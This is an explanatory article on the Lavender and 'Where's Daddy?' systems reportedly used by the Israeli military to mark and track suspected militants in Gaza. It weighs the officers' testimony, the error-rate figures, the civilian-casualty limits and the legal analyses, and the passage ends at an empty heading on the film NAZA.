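# The Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" targeting systems reported in Gaza

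## What was known before April 2024, and how the story was reported

Lavender is a software tool that the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. What the tool did is in dispute. In *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, Yuval Abraham reported that it rated how likely almost every resident of Gaza was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, two Palestinian armed groups. At its peak, he reported, it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. Others described a second tool, "Where's Daddy?", which signalled when a marked person had entered the family home so that the air force could bomb the home. The military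 denies that it uses AI to identify militants and describes Lavender as a database in which analysts cross-reference intelligence.

### How Israel selected human targets in earlier wars

In the Israeli military, a "human target" used to mean a senior militant whom the air force could kill at home even with civilians nearby. To get authority for such a strike, an officer first had to establish that the person was a legitimate target, a process the military calls incrimination. According to Abraham's sources, the officer cross-checked the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, found his address and contact details, and then learned in real time when he was at home. The list held a few dozen names, so staff could take them one by one. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives a similar description from several people who had developed targets in earlier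 wars, who added that a legal adviser signed off each decision.

This procedure served three rules of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs how wars are fought. Distinction requires an attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The duty to verify requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. Lawyers disagree about how far distinction protects people who work for an armed group without fighting for it. Even when a man is a lawful target, bombing his house may be disproportionate, and therefore unlawful, because of who else is inside. Abraham's sources said this was why, in earlier wars, the military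 bombed only senior commanders at home.

*‘A mass assassination factory’*, +972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, recounts several earlier strikes on homes. In 2002 the Israeli air force bombed the house of Salah Shehade, then head of Hamas's military wing, and killed him, his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians, 11 of them children. After the outcry, the military used a much smaller bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003, and they escaped. In the 2008 war, an Israeli general said that the air force was hitting the family homes of senior Hamas officials, but only after warning the families. The practice had grown by 2014. In that year's war, 606 people from families whose homes Israel bombed died, about a quarter of all civilian deaths, and a UN report described "a new pattern".

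Israel was bombing family homes well before 2023. The officers describe a change in the rank and number of the men it targeted. A security official who had worked on earlier operations told +972 Magazine that the military did not regularly mark the homes of junior Hamas members in those years. Even when the file predicted no more than five civilian deaths, he said, the military approved a strike only if a senior commander was known to live in the house. After the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240, the military decided to treat every operative of Hamas's military wing as a human target, according to Abraham's sources. The old incrimination process was too slow for a list of tens of thousands.

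### The bottleneck and the "targets machine"

Two years before the war, an Israeli intelligence officer, Brigadier General Y.S (2021), wrote in *The Human-Machine Team* that humans "are the bottleneck" in producing targets. He imagined a military that enters a war with 80,000 targets and adds 1,500 more each day, and calculated that preparing the first list by hand would take thousands of analysts and years of work. He proposed a "targets machine" that would learn from large amounts of data and suggest targets for people to consider.

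Five sources in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit and the reported developer of Lavender, told Abraham that their commander had written the book. Davies and McKernan named him in the Guardian as Yossi Sariel, after his book on Amazon led back to a private Google account (*Identity of IDF intelligence chief is revealed by his e-book's digital trail*). Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024, in the aftermath of the intelligence failure of 7 October 2023 (Israel Hayom, *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation*, 2024).

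The book's method is ordinary machine learning from labelled examples. Developers start with cases whose answer they already know, such as people whom analysts have established to be militants or non-militants, and label each one. They describe every case by its features, which are facts a computer can record. Sariel's examples include sharing a WhatsApp group with a member of the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, getting a new phone every few months, and changing address often. Training software adjusts the weight of each feature until the combined score is high for cases with one label and low for the others. The developers can then use the program to score someone nobody has investigated.

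That score measures only how closely a person resembles the examples. A militant's cousin who phones the same people and moves house as often may resemble him closely. The results also depend heavily on the labels, since a program trained on a loose definition of "militant" will mark people who fit that definition. Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which a person is marked. A lower threshold catches more militants but usually also marks more people who are not militants. The usual measure of such errors is precision, the share of marked people who really belong to the group. If a program marks 100 people and 80 of them are militants, its precision is 80 percent, regardless of how many militants it missed. Developers should measure precision on cases not used in training. Sariel recommends this test and adds that a match of 70 or 80 percent is usually good enough.

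Abraham presents Sariel's machine as similar to Lavender, and the sample features do describe people. But the book's worked example is a search for places. The machine looks for rocket launchers that Hezbollah has hidden in Lebanese towns and checks whether fighters are manning them at a given moment, so that the air force can strike when it will do least harm to civilians. Sariel also insists that analysts and software make the decisions together. The Guardian noted that the officers' accounts leave out the specific data used to train Lavender, and the book's list of features can't be assumed to describe that data. The book shows that the head of the unit wanted to automate target production and understood how to do it, but it is weaker evidence of what his unit built.

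### Colonel Yoav's lecture

In 2023, the commander of Unit 8200's centre for data science and AI, whom the military identified only as "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University's AI week. Ynet, an Israeli news site, quoted him on a tool that could locate "dangerous individuals" within a pool of people in seconds, a search that had once taken hundreds of hours. He said the unit had used it to find leaders of Hamas rocket units during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021. According to the Jerusalem Post, he said the method was to take a known subgroup, work out its close circle of personal connections, calculate the relevant features, and rank the results. Abraham later obtained footage and slides of the talk. By his account, the slides show a system that is fed data on existing Hamas operatives and then rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and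 determine the threshold", the colonel said, and he stressed that humans take the final decisions.

The colonel's description closely resembles what the officers said about Lavender a year later, including the adjustable threshold, but nobody has shown that the two are the same tool. The colonel did not use the name in any published account of the talk, and Abraham writes only of machines "like Lavender". Some details also fit poorly. Ynet reported that the 2021 system picked out unit leaders from a large pool of *known* militants, which is an easier and less dangerous task than finding unknown militants among two million residents. Abraham also writes that the military developed Lavender to create human targets in the current war, while the colonel's tool was already in use in 2021. Lavender may be a later version of that tool or a related system. Either way, it is hard to maintain that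 the general idea was foreign to Unit 8200, because the officer in charge of its AI work had described ranking people this way to an audience.

### The Gospel

Before April 2024, the public knew most about a different tool, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew). On 2 November 2023 the military announced that it was using the Gospel to produce targets "at a fast pace". The military said the software recommends a target to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on. At the end of that month, +972 Magazine published testimony from seven current and former members of the intelligence community. They said that the Gospel's recommendations included private homes where suspected operatives lived, and one former officer called the result a "mass assassination factory". Abraham later said that the Gospel marks buildings and structures, while Lavender marks people. That distinction was less clear in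 the 2023 reporting. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government, told Brumfiel (2023), in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*, that the Gospel could recommend anything from a command post to an individual fighter.

The new tools were attractive because they produced targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that the military used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in May 2021 its new machine had produced 100 in a day. Mimran's estimate was lower, at around 200 in ten to twelve days, compared with 50 to 100 in 300 days for a team of 20 officers. The colonel's lecture also gives a figure of 200, but attributes it to Unit 8200's new methods in the same operation. It is therefore unclear which tool produced these targets, or whether Kochavi, Mimran and the colonel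 were counting the same thing. The demand for more targets is well documented. Sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force had run out of targets of military value after attacking 100 to 200 a day for a few weeks at most. In the first 35 days of the new war it attacked 15,000, or more than 400 a day. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, which summarises a later Washington Post investigation, also reports that the military turned to the Gospel as its prepared stock of targets dwindled.

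A review of the 2021 fighting by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a group that promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, had already found that the military did not keep the candidate targets its analysts rejected. The Gospel therefore had many examples of targets but lacked examples of things that only looked like targets, which, Brumfiel reported, biased its training. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, pointed out that the military had never explained how the system creates a target, and argued that commanders would want several people to cross-check each one. RUSI thought it much more likely that the software was helping analysts pull intelligence together and spot patterns in it.

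### Six officers and two publications

Abraham's report appeared on 3 April 2024. He writes that his six sources, all officers, had served in the war and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. He identifies some by a single initial and does not identify the others. Many of the claims come from fewer than six people. For instance, four gave the figure of 37,000, and two gave the number of civilians the military would accept killing alongside a junior militant.

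The sources seem to have had different motives. GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* describes a 2025 journalism festival where Abraham sorted his wartime sources into whistleblowers who felt they had taken part in crimes and people who talked freely because they saw nothing wrong. The Lavender report is consistent with this, since one source objected to how the military had trained the tool and another defended its errors as acceptable in wartime. A concerted smear is less plausible when critics and defenders of a policy describe it in much the same terms. But the sources could still have shared a misunderstanding of how the software worked, and a single journalist chose whom to quote.

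The Guardian published its own article almost at once, relying for its account of Lavender on the same six witnesses. They had given their testimony to Abraham, and the paper received their accounts before publication. The Guardian's own sources on earlier wars described the legal adviser's sign-off, which supports the account of the old procedure. The paper also asked outside lawyers about the officers' claims. One of them, Sarah Harrison, formerly of the US Department of Defense, said that a military cannot fix one tolerable number of civilian deaths for a whole category of targets and call every strike proportionate. The lawyers were judging what the officers had described and had no knowledge of their own about the strikes. The article also included a long reply from the military.

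Much of the later coverage overlooked this. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* said that the Guardian's article drew on the same sources. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* attributed the story to "reports from The Guardian and +972 Magazine", which a reader could easily take for two investigations, and Ynet presented it to Israelis as a Guardian report. Fortune (2024) was more careful and wrote that it could not verify the officers' accounts.

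Local Call also works under military censorship. Meron Rapoport, one of its editors, told the festival audience that Israeli outlets must submit any news involving the army to the censor. In 2023 the censor blocked 613 articles and interfered with more than 2,700, and both figures more than doubled in 2024. Rapoport thought self-censorship was worse, because reporters do not even start some stories that they expect the censor to stop. He did not discuss the Lavender report, so it is unknown whether the censor cut anything from it.

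## How officers say Lavender marked people

When the military decided to target every operative of Hamas's military wing, its intelligence officers did not know who the junior ones were, so they got the names from Lavender. A senior officer called B. told Abraham that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war.

### From surveillance data to a list

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender analysed information that Israel had collected on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents through mass surveillance. Its developers trained it on data about known operatives of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then rated almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target.

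The officers said little about the features Lavender used. Three people familiar with the systems gave the Washington Post more detail for a December 2024 investigation, which The Jerusalem Post summarised. They said a person's score could rise if their name appeared in Hamas files, or if they showed signs that Sariel's book uses as examples, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant or often changing phones. Either the book was closer to Unit 8200's practice than the officers' testimony alone could show, or these three sources had read it. They also dated Lavender to 2020. If that is right, Lavender could be the tool in Colonel Yoav's lecture, and Abraham was mistaken about when the military developed it.

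Changing phones does not make anyone a lawful target, but it can be a sign that someone is one. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, calls such a fact a proxy feature. A soldier's uniform is a proxy too, but usually a reliable one. Militants in Gaza do not set themselves apart from civilians in this way, so the software has to combine many weak signs. In Wolf's example, a person with one of ten such features is only slightly more likely than anyone else to be a target, while a person with all ten has a 90 percent probability of being one.

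It is uncertain how the developers trained Lavender. Human Rights Watch, which had no access to the tool, concluded from the colonel's lecture that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, used "positive unlabeled learning". Developers using this method label only the people they believe to be militants, so the unlabelled group contains both civilians and undiscovered militants. They can investigate a sample of the people the program marks and count the mistakes, so Human Rights Watch goes too far in objecting that the method relies largely on guesswork when applied to a whole population. But with no confirmed civilians in the data, developers have few other ways to find out how often the program is wrong. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin, a researcher at Leiden University who also had no access to the tool, instead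 describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning.

The length of the list depended on the rating threshold and on how the military defined a "Hamas operative". B. said that Lavender generated 37,000 potential human targets "at its peak", but that the number changed all the time with "where you set the bar". He said commanders were shouting for more targets, and on days when the officers had run out, they attacked at a lower threshold. At other times the military changed who counted as a militant by broadening the definition, and the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. thought bombing them was a waste, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. The figure of 37,000 is therefore the size of the list at one setting, which nobody has published.

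### The 90 percent result

Abraham's sources said that officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool for about the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people it had marked. They found that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases, and the military approved its sweeping use. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat Lavender's marking of someone as a militant essentially as an order. They did not have to find out why the software had marked the person or look at the raw intelligence.

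The staff checked only people whom Lavender had marked, so they measured its precision, the share of marked people who were marked correctly. This is a much more demanding standard than classifying 90 percent of the population correctly. A program that wrongly marked one in ten of Gaza's civilians would have put more than 200,000 of them on the list.

A 10 percent error rate on a list of 37,000 would mean 3,700 people marked in error. If the sample contained 300 people, which is an assumption, the 95 percent margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or about 3.4 percentage points. The true error rate could then plausibly be between 6.6 and 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The 2026 documentary *NAZA* mentions a higher rate, 15 percent.

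The margin of error accounts only for chance in the sampling, and there are bigger reasons for doubt. One is what the staff counted as correct. By Abraham's account, they checked "affiliation with Hamas", an organisation that also ran Gaza's government, ministries and police. He infers that the other 10 percent did not belong to the military wing at all. Even if he is right, some of the 90 percent may not have belonged to it either. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes a similar point when it describes the 10 percent as errors by the military's own "lax criteria".

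The result also applies only to the threshold the staff used when they drew the sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 people score above a strict threshold and 90 percent of them are militants. If the military then lowers the threshold and adds another 17,000 people, of whom 60 percent are militants, the list has 37,000 names, 8,800 of them wrong, and its precision drops to 76 percent. No officer describes a new test after the threshold or the definition changed. The Guardian reports that Unit 8200 was refining the algorithm and its search parameters in the first few weeks of the war, so later lists may have come from a different version. The check also could not show how many militants Lavender had missed, because the sample included only people it had marked.

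Estimates of Hamas's strength are another reason for caution. According to the Guardian, the United States and Israel put its military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people before the war, while Lavender marked 37,000 at its peak. The gap does not measure Lavender's errors, because Lavender also covered Islamic Jihad and the estimates may have been too low (a military database leaked in 2025 gives a different count). But if 90 percent of the 37,000 were operatives, Lavender correctly identified 33,300, more than the highest estimate of Hamas's whole armed strength. It would have done this within weeks, although Israel had not been tracking the group's junior members. Unless Islamic Jihad accounts for a good part of the list, the 37,000 more likely reflect a loose definition, a low threshold or both.

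The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. By his account, it was nearly over when the military approved Lavender for sweeping use. Another source said that everyone on the list became a target for tracking a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. How many people died because of a Lavender rating depends a good deal on which account is right.

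### Twenty seconds

Abraham's sources said that before approving a strike on a junior militant, officers checked only that the person Lavender had marked was a man. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. B. said that officers had checked more at first but stopped doing so once the software seemed to be getting it right. He said it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The strike still depended on an estimate of how many civilians it would kill. The military says that an analyst independently examines every target.

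Several sources described checking that a target was male, but only one gave the figure of 20 seconds, so it is unknown how typical that was. It is also unclear which source gave it. Abraham attributes it to B., who also gave the warmest defence of the software, while the Guardian attributes the figure and the defence to two different users.

At that speed, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, or little more than five working weeks for one officer. This is only an illustration, since no source says officers reviewed the whole list. Spending an hour on each name would have taken 37,000 hours, which a hundred officers working 12-hour days could have completed in a month. That would have slowed the bombing considerably, but an intelligence corps whose largest unit has several thousand people could have managed it.

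### How the mistakes happened

Checking that a target was male could catch a woman on the list, but it could not distinguish a civilian man from a militant. According to the sources, Lavender sometimes marked people, including police, civil defence workers and relatives of militants, because their communications resembled those of known operatives. It also marked residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to one. One source said it marked some minors because being over 17 was typical of an operative but not required.

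Some of these errors probably began in the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. He objected that, even if these people were lawful targets, training the program on them would lead it to mark civilians with no connection to Hamas, because a civil defence worker phones the same sort of people as other civilians do.

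B. thought that most of the mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", and the military then bombed that person at home with his family. In these cases Lavender may have been right about the militant, and the error was to assume that he still had the phone. Another source said that Gazans changed phones constantly during the war and that no automatic system could reliably match numbers to people. If the staff who checked the sample looked only at whether each named person was affiliated with Hamas, their 10 percent figure would leave out the mistakes that B. considered most common.

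Several officers knew about the errors and still defended the method. B. said that Lavender had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source argued that officers should spend time on full verification only for senior commanders. He said there was no time in war to incriminate everyone, so officers accepted the software's margin of error, including the risk of attacking the wrong person. A third called the junior militants "garbage targets" but found bombing them more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises for deterrence. B.'s argument has some merit, because angry and exhausted people make bad decisions about whom to kill. But it supports using the software to restrain human judgement, and the officers describe using it in place of a check.

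### Accounts from other witnesses

Sophia Goodfriend interviewed several Israeli intelligence veterans for the London Review of Books in 2024. Her sources confirmed that the military had used Lavender, the Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" widely in Gaza. One reservist, whom she calls David, had volunteered for a passive surveillance unit. When the war began, his commander turned it into a targeting unit. The people it had been watching became possible targets, although many had no part in Hamas's military operations. The unit passed its lists to the air force. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards", he said. Alon, an analyst who returned to his old base two days after the attack, told her that the military wanted to hit hundreds of targets a day and found it simplest to "let the machines do it".

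This supports what Abraham's sources said about the pressure for targets and the looser standards, but it does not confirm their numbers. David never says his unit's lists came from Lavender, and Goodfriend takes the 20-second figure from what whistleblowers had told other reporters.

The Washington Post's investigation gives firmer support to the claim that Lavender scored people, since its three sources also said the system rated how likely people were to belong to an armed group. It also found that senior officers had disagreed about the quality of AI-produced intelligence and about whether anyone was checking the recommendations closely enough. One internal audit found that the military's software could not tell whether *batikh*, the word for watermelon, was being used by Hamas members as code for a bomb or simply meant the fruit. The audit concerned intercepted conversations, and nothing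 ties it to Lavender's ratings. But if Lavender used transcripts of phone calls, as Goodfriend reports, such misreadings could have affected its ratings. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

### What the duty to verify requires

The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Wolf thinks this duty is probably also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. He uses the reported account of Lavender as his example without assuming it is true.

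Most of the legal debate has been about the officer who approves the target. Wolf argues that the duty to take care starts much earlier, with the choice to use software at all, and also covers the choice of features and threshold, the human review, and the final step of locating the right person. Otherwise, an army could carefully decide whom it may attack and then lawfully bomb the wrong man through carelessness.

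In deciding which precautions are feasible, states may consider the time and staff a precaution would require and the militants it would cause them to miss. On Wolf's reading, they must take a precaution when its benefit to civilians outweighs those drawbacks. He imagines a strict threshold at which 99 percent of the marked people are real targets but half of all targets are missed. Before relaxing it, a commander has to weigh the additional targets marked against the additional civilians marked. B. explains why officers lowered the threshold, but he doesn't describe anyone making that comparison.

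Measuring the error rate is a precaution, and an army needs the result to judge whether further precautions are worthwhile. The officers say the military measured it at least once. A reviewer can also catch mistakes by checking a fact the software has not used, such as the person's sex, or by looking at some of the underlying data and judging whether the result is plausible. The officers describe only the sex check. Under Wolf's test, whether the law required a longer review depends on how many mistakes it would have caught and how much it would have delayed the attacks. Because the military was bombing people at home, each mistake caught could have saved a whole family, which makes the case for a longer review much stronger.

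Andersin leaves no room for such weighing. In her Lieber Institute article, she writes that a 20-second check of a target's sex can never satisfy the principle of distinction, and that it is unlawful to keep using a flawed system without safeguards when civilian deaths are foreseeable. In *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (2025), she recommends that commanders learn more about how these systems work and take enough time to verify their output. Her conclusion about the 20-second check is hard to avoid if there was no other review between the rating and the strike. Wolf's approach is better suited to deciding how much review would have been enough.

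Human Rights Watch objects to the rating itself. Under the laws of war, people are presumed to be civilians, while a system that scores a whole population treats everyone as a suspect to some degree. Officers could still respect that presumption if they used a high score only as a reason to investigate, but not if the score alone decided a person's status. Human Rights Watch says that if officers act on the output without sufficient scrutiny and civilians are harmed, this would violate the laws of war and could amount to war crimes.

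Taylor Kate Woodcock, an international lawyer, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, go further in *Automating civilian harm*, a paper published in June 2026, which they discussed that September with the German site netzpolitik.org (*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, 2026). Like Human Rights Watch, they describe Lavender as positive unlabeled learning, and they argue that using such software leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. In a conference talk, *AI as moral red herring in warfare* (2026), Rehak contends that the phrase "AI-enabled targeted killing" hides the real goal of these systems, which he says is to produce civilian harm. The officers' testimony supports part of this. Whoever sets a threshold accepts some mistakes in advance, and the officers say that the military knew its error rate. But they describe the mistakes as harm the military was willing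 to accept, which is different from harm it intended.

Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software should produce more false targets than people do. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, reports supporters' claim that it can reduce human error and civilian harm, but finds this hard to reconcile with the evidence from Gaza. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, suggests that software could compare the images behind a casualty estimate with newer ones and point out an extra car beside a building. It could also warn officers that the vehicle under surveillance is no longer the one they had been following. A similar warning that a phone had changed hands would have addressed the mistake that B. saw most often.

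## How officers say people were tracked home, and how many civilian deaths were allowed

The military still had to locate the people Lavender marked and decide when to bomb them. Abraham's sources said addresses were easy to find because almost everyone in Gaza had a family home and the surveillance systems could link people to houses automatically. To learn when someone was at home, the military used several tracking programs, including "Where's Daddy?".

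### Waiting for people to come home

Officers copied names from the list into the tracking program, which could follow thousands of people at once. When a tracked person appeared to have entered his house, the program alerted a targeting officer, who marked the house for bombing. The strike often came at night. B. recalled that the air force would bomb all the marked houses at 5 a.m.

In the first two weeks, officers entered the names of several thousand people to be tracked, including Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. It is unclear how many of these names came from Lavender. Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to add. One said he added about 1,200 people on his own initiative one day because the number of attacks had dropped, and that this later struck him as "a serious decision".

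An officer called A. said the military bombed suspects at home "as a first option" because it was much easier. The sources said that in these strikes the military chose to attack men in houses where no military activity was taking place, though they accepted that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools. The military told the Guardian that it rejects the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", which leaves open whether it preferred to strike suspects there. According to UN figures, 6,120 of the people who died in the first month, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. That fits with frequent strikes on homes, but it does not show whom the military was targeting or how it had found them.

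*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published later in The New York Times, describes a very similar method without using the name "Where's Daddy?". It reports that software compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the software recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them to decide whether they had found a wanted militant. Some officers confirmed a target only if they heard him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, being listed in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

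Kingsley and his colleagues had much broader evidence than Abraham. They interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets, and they reviewed dozens of military records. Sixteen people told them about databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, including one code-named Lavender. At least ten of the sixteen were not among Abraham's six sources. Kingsley and his colleagues describe Lavender much as the military does, but the three officers' account of how some units used it is close to Abraham's.

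### Cheap bombs for junior suspects

Three of Abraham's sources said that the military used only unguided bombs to kill junior suspects, to save more expensive ones. "You don't want to waste expensive bombs on unimportant people", said an officer called C. A junior suspect in a high-rise was fairly safe, because hitting him would have required a costly bomb that can destroy a single floor. If he lived in a building with only a few floors, officers could have the whole building collapsed with everyone inside.

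C. also said that guided bombs were scarce, and two officers told Kingsley that by November the air force was running low on the kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones. The military told the Guardian that unguided bombs are standard weapons, which its pilots use with "a high level of precision". But accurate aim does little to protect a family at home if the bomb is large enough to destroy the house.

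On 10 October 2023 a guided one-ton bomb killed Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, and 20 of his relatives. It flattened the three-storey building where he was visiting his siblings. Before attacking his home in 2014, the military had phoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone got out, including al-Najjar. An order of 7 October 2023 made roof warnings optional, and officers said they rarely used them after that. Such warnings are of little use when the aim is to kill the target at home, because they give him time to leave along with his family.

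### Estimating who was inside

In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time checking how many people were in a house before a strike. In this one, Abraham's sources said, they left the job to software, which multiplied two numbers:

expected people in the house = residents before the war × share of the neighbourhood's residents still there

A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood was therefore counted as having five people. Officers did not watch the house to check the estimate. One source said the model "was not connected to reality" and recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

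Seventeen soldiers and officials described the same model to Kingsley. They said the military had divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most a few blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Power cuts and network failures could make people seem to have left, and phone masts could place a phone in the wrong neighbourhood.

The main problem is that people crowd together in wartime, and even a perfect count of phones would not have solved it. Suppose ten houses had ten residents each, and half of the residents have fled. The model estimates five people in every house. If the 50 who stayed have gathered in two of the houses, each of those holds 25. The estimate is then wrong for every house, even though the neighbourhood total is correct. An officer with a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths could approve a strike on any of the houses, including the two that hold 25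 people.

Something similar happened on 16 November 2023, when the military hit the Malaka family's house on the edge of Gaza City. The military said it was targeting a Hamas tunnel. Sixteen relatives had lived in the house before the war, but two surviving brothers said 52 people were inside during the strike and at least 42 died. Unless phone use had risen since the war began, the model could not have estimated more than 16 occupants. Because most of the neighbourhood had left, Kingsley concluded that the model would have estimated only a handful.

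Officers had better methods. They sometimes hacked a target's phone to listen to the people around him, or traced the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. They often lacked the time to do this for junior suspects. From November, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and Israeli air force analysts asked for more drone surveillance. According to internal assessments, the military did little about the analysts' request for at least several weeks. The military did not address questions about the model in its statement to Kingsley.

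### When the target had already left

One of Abraham's sources said his team located a target at home at 8 p.m., but the air force did not bomb the house until 3 a.m. By then the man had moved to another house with his family, and two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. Three sources witnessed a strike on a family home whose target turned out to be absent. Kingsley found a similar case from mid-November 2023, in which the military attacked a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after last checking where he was. The strike killed two women, but he survived. Eight officers said gaps of several hours between the last check and the strike were common.

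These mistakes add to Lavender's. The military's sample suggested that 90 of 100 marked people really are militants. If that is right and, to use invented figures, 90 percent of those militants still have the phone that officers are tracking, and 80 percent of those are still at home when the bomb falls, then about 65 of the 100 strikes (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) would reach a militant. The other 35 would hit a house without reaching one. An error in the household estimate doesn't affect whether the target dies, but it can mean that a strike approved on the expectation of five civilian deaths kills 25.

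The military could have learned how often this happened by checking after its strikes. In earlier wars, intelligence staff found out whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said the military dropped this check for junior suspects to save time. Eleven officers told Kingsley that even when the military reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the dead civilians. The military says it assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. Hundreds of reviews is a small number compared with the 15,000 targets the air force attacked in the first 35 days.

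### How many civilian deaths officers could accept

Before a strike, officers compared the estimate for the house with a limit on expected civilian deaths. A., who worked in a target operation room, and B. were the two officers who gave Abraham a figure for junior operatives. Kingsley's figures come from military orders, and his team verified the content of those orders with officers who knew them.

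| Target | Abraham's sources | Kingsley |
|---|---|---|
| Junior operative, first weeks | 15 in the first week (B.); up to 20 (A.) | Up to 20, from 1 p.m. on 7 October |
| Junior operative, later | Down to five after a week, then up again (B.); lower late in his service (A.) | From 5 November, special permission needed for more than ten if the target posed no imminent threat |
| Senior commander | More than 100 (B.); about 300 in one case (another source) | More than 100 on a few occasions, with approval from senior generals or politicians |

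The order of 7 October matches A.'s figure exactly, but B.'s figures fit less well. The military's four standard risk levels allowed zero, five, ten or 20 civilian deaths, not 15, and Kingsley does not report a drop to five in October. Perhaps B.'s unit had its own limits, or he misremembered. B. also said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" in the houses. If so, the limit can hardly have restrained them.

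Both accounts say the military had previously allowed far fewer civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said it had allowed none in strikes on low-ranking militants. Kingsley found that in past wars with Hamas, officers often had to conclude that a strike would harm no civilians. They could sometimes risk up to five, and only rarely ten or more. In the American-led war against Islamic State, the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, and a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, according to Peter Gersten, a general who helped run that campaign.

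B. recalled a strike on 2 December 2023 aimed at a senior commander, Wisam Farhat, who led a Hamas battalion. He said officers knew it would kill more than 100 civilians. Another source said the military authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October. A resident of the refugee camp where Nofal died remembered rescuers pulling out around 50 bodies on the first day of a five-day search. An authorised figure is a forecast or a limit, and the actual toll can be lower or, as in the Malaka house, far higher.

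Kingsley also found an 8 October order that let a day's strikes together endanger up to 500 civilians. Officials called the limit a precaution to restrain the bombing. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, said mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. The military removed the limit two days later. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, nearly five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere. This suggests that officers used their new authority, although Airwars could not know how many deaths the officers had expected.

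The military acknowledged to Kingsley that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, citing the scale of the attack and Hamas's use of tunnels and civilian areas, and said that its methods had remained lawful. In 2026 it said that its binding directives had "never granted automatic authorization" for strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative. This is consistent with the order of 7 October if 20 was the most that a mid-ranking officer could approve and he still had to judge whether each strike was justified. But A., who was describing what officers did rather than what the directives said, said that they could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, with 20 civilian deaths allowed, and that "in practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist".

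### What the film *NAZA* adds

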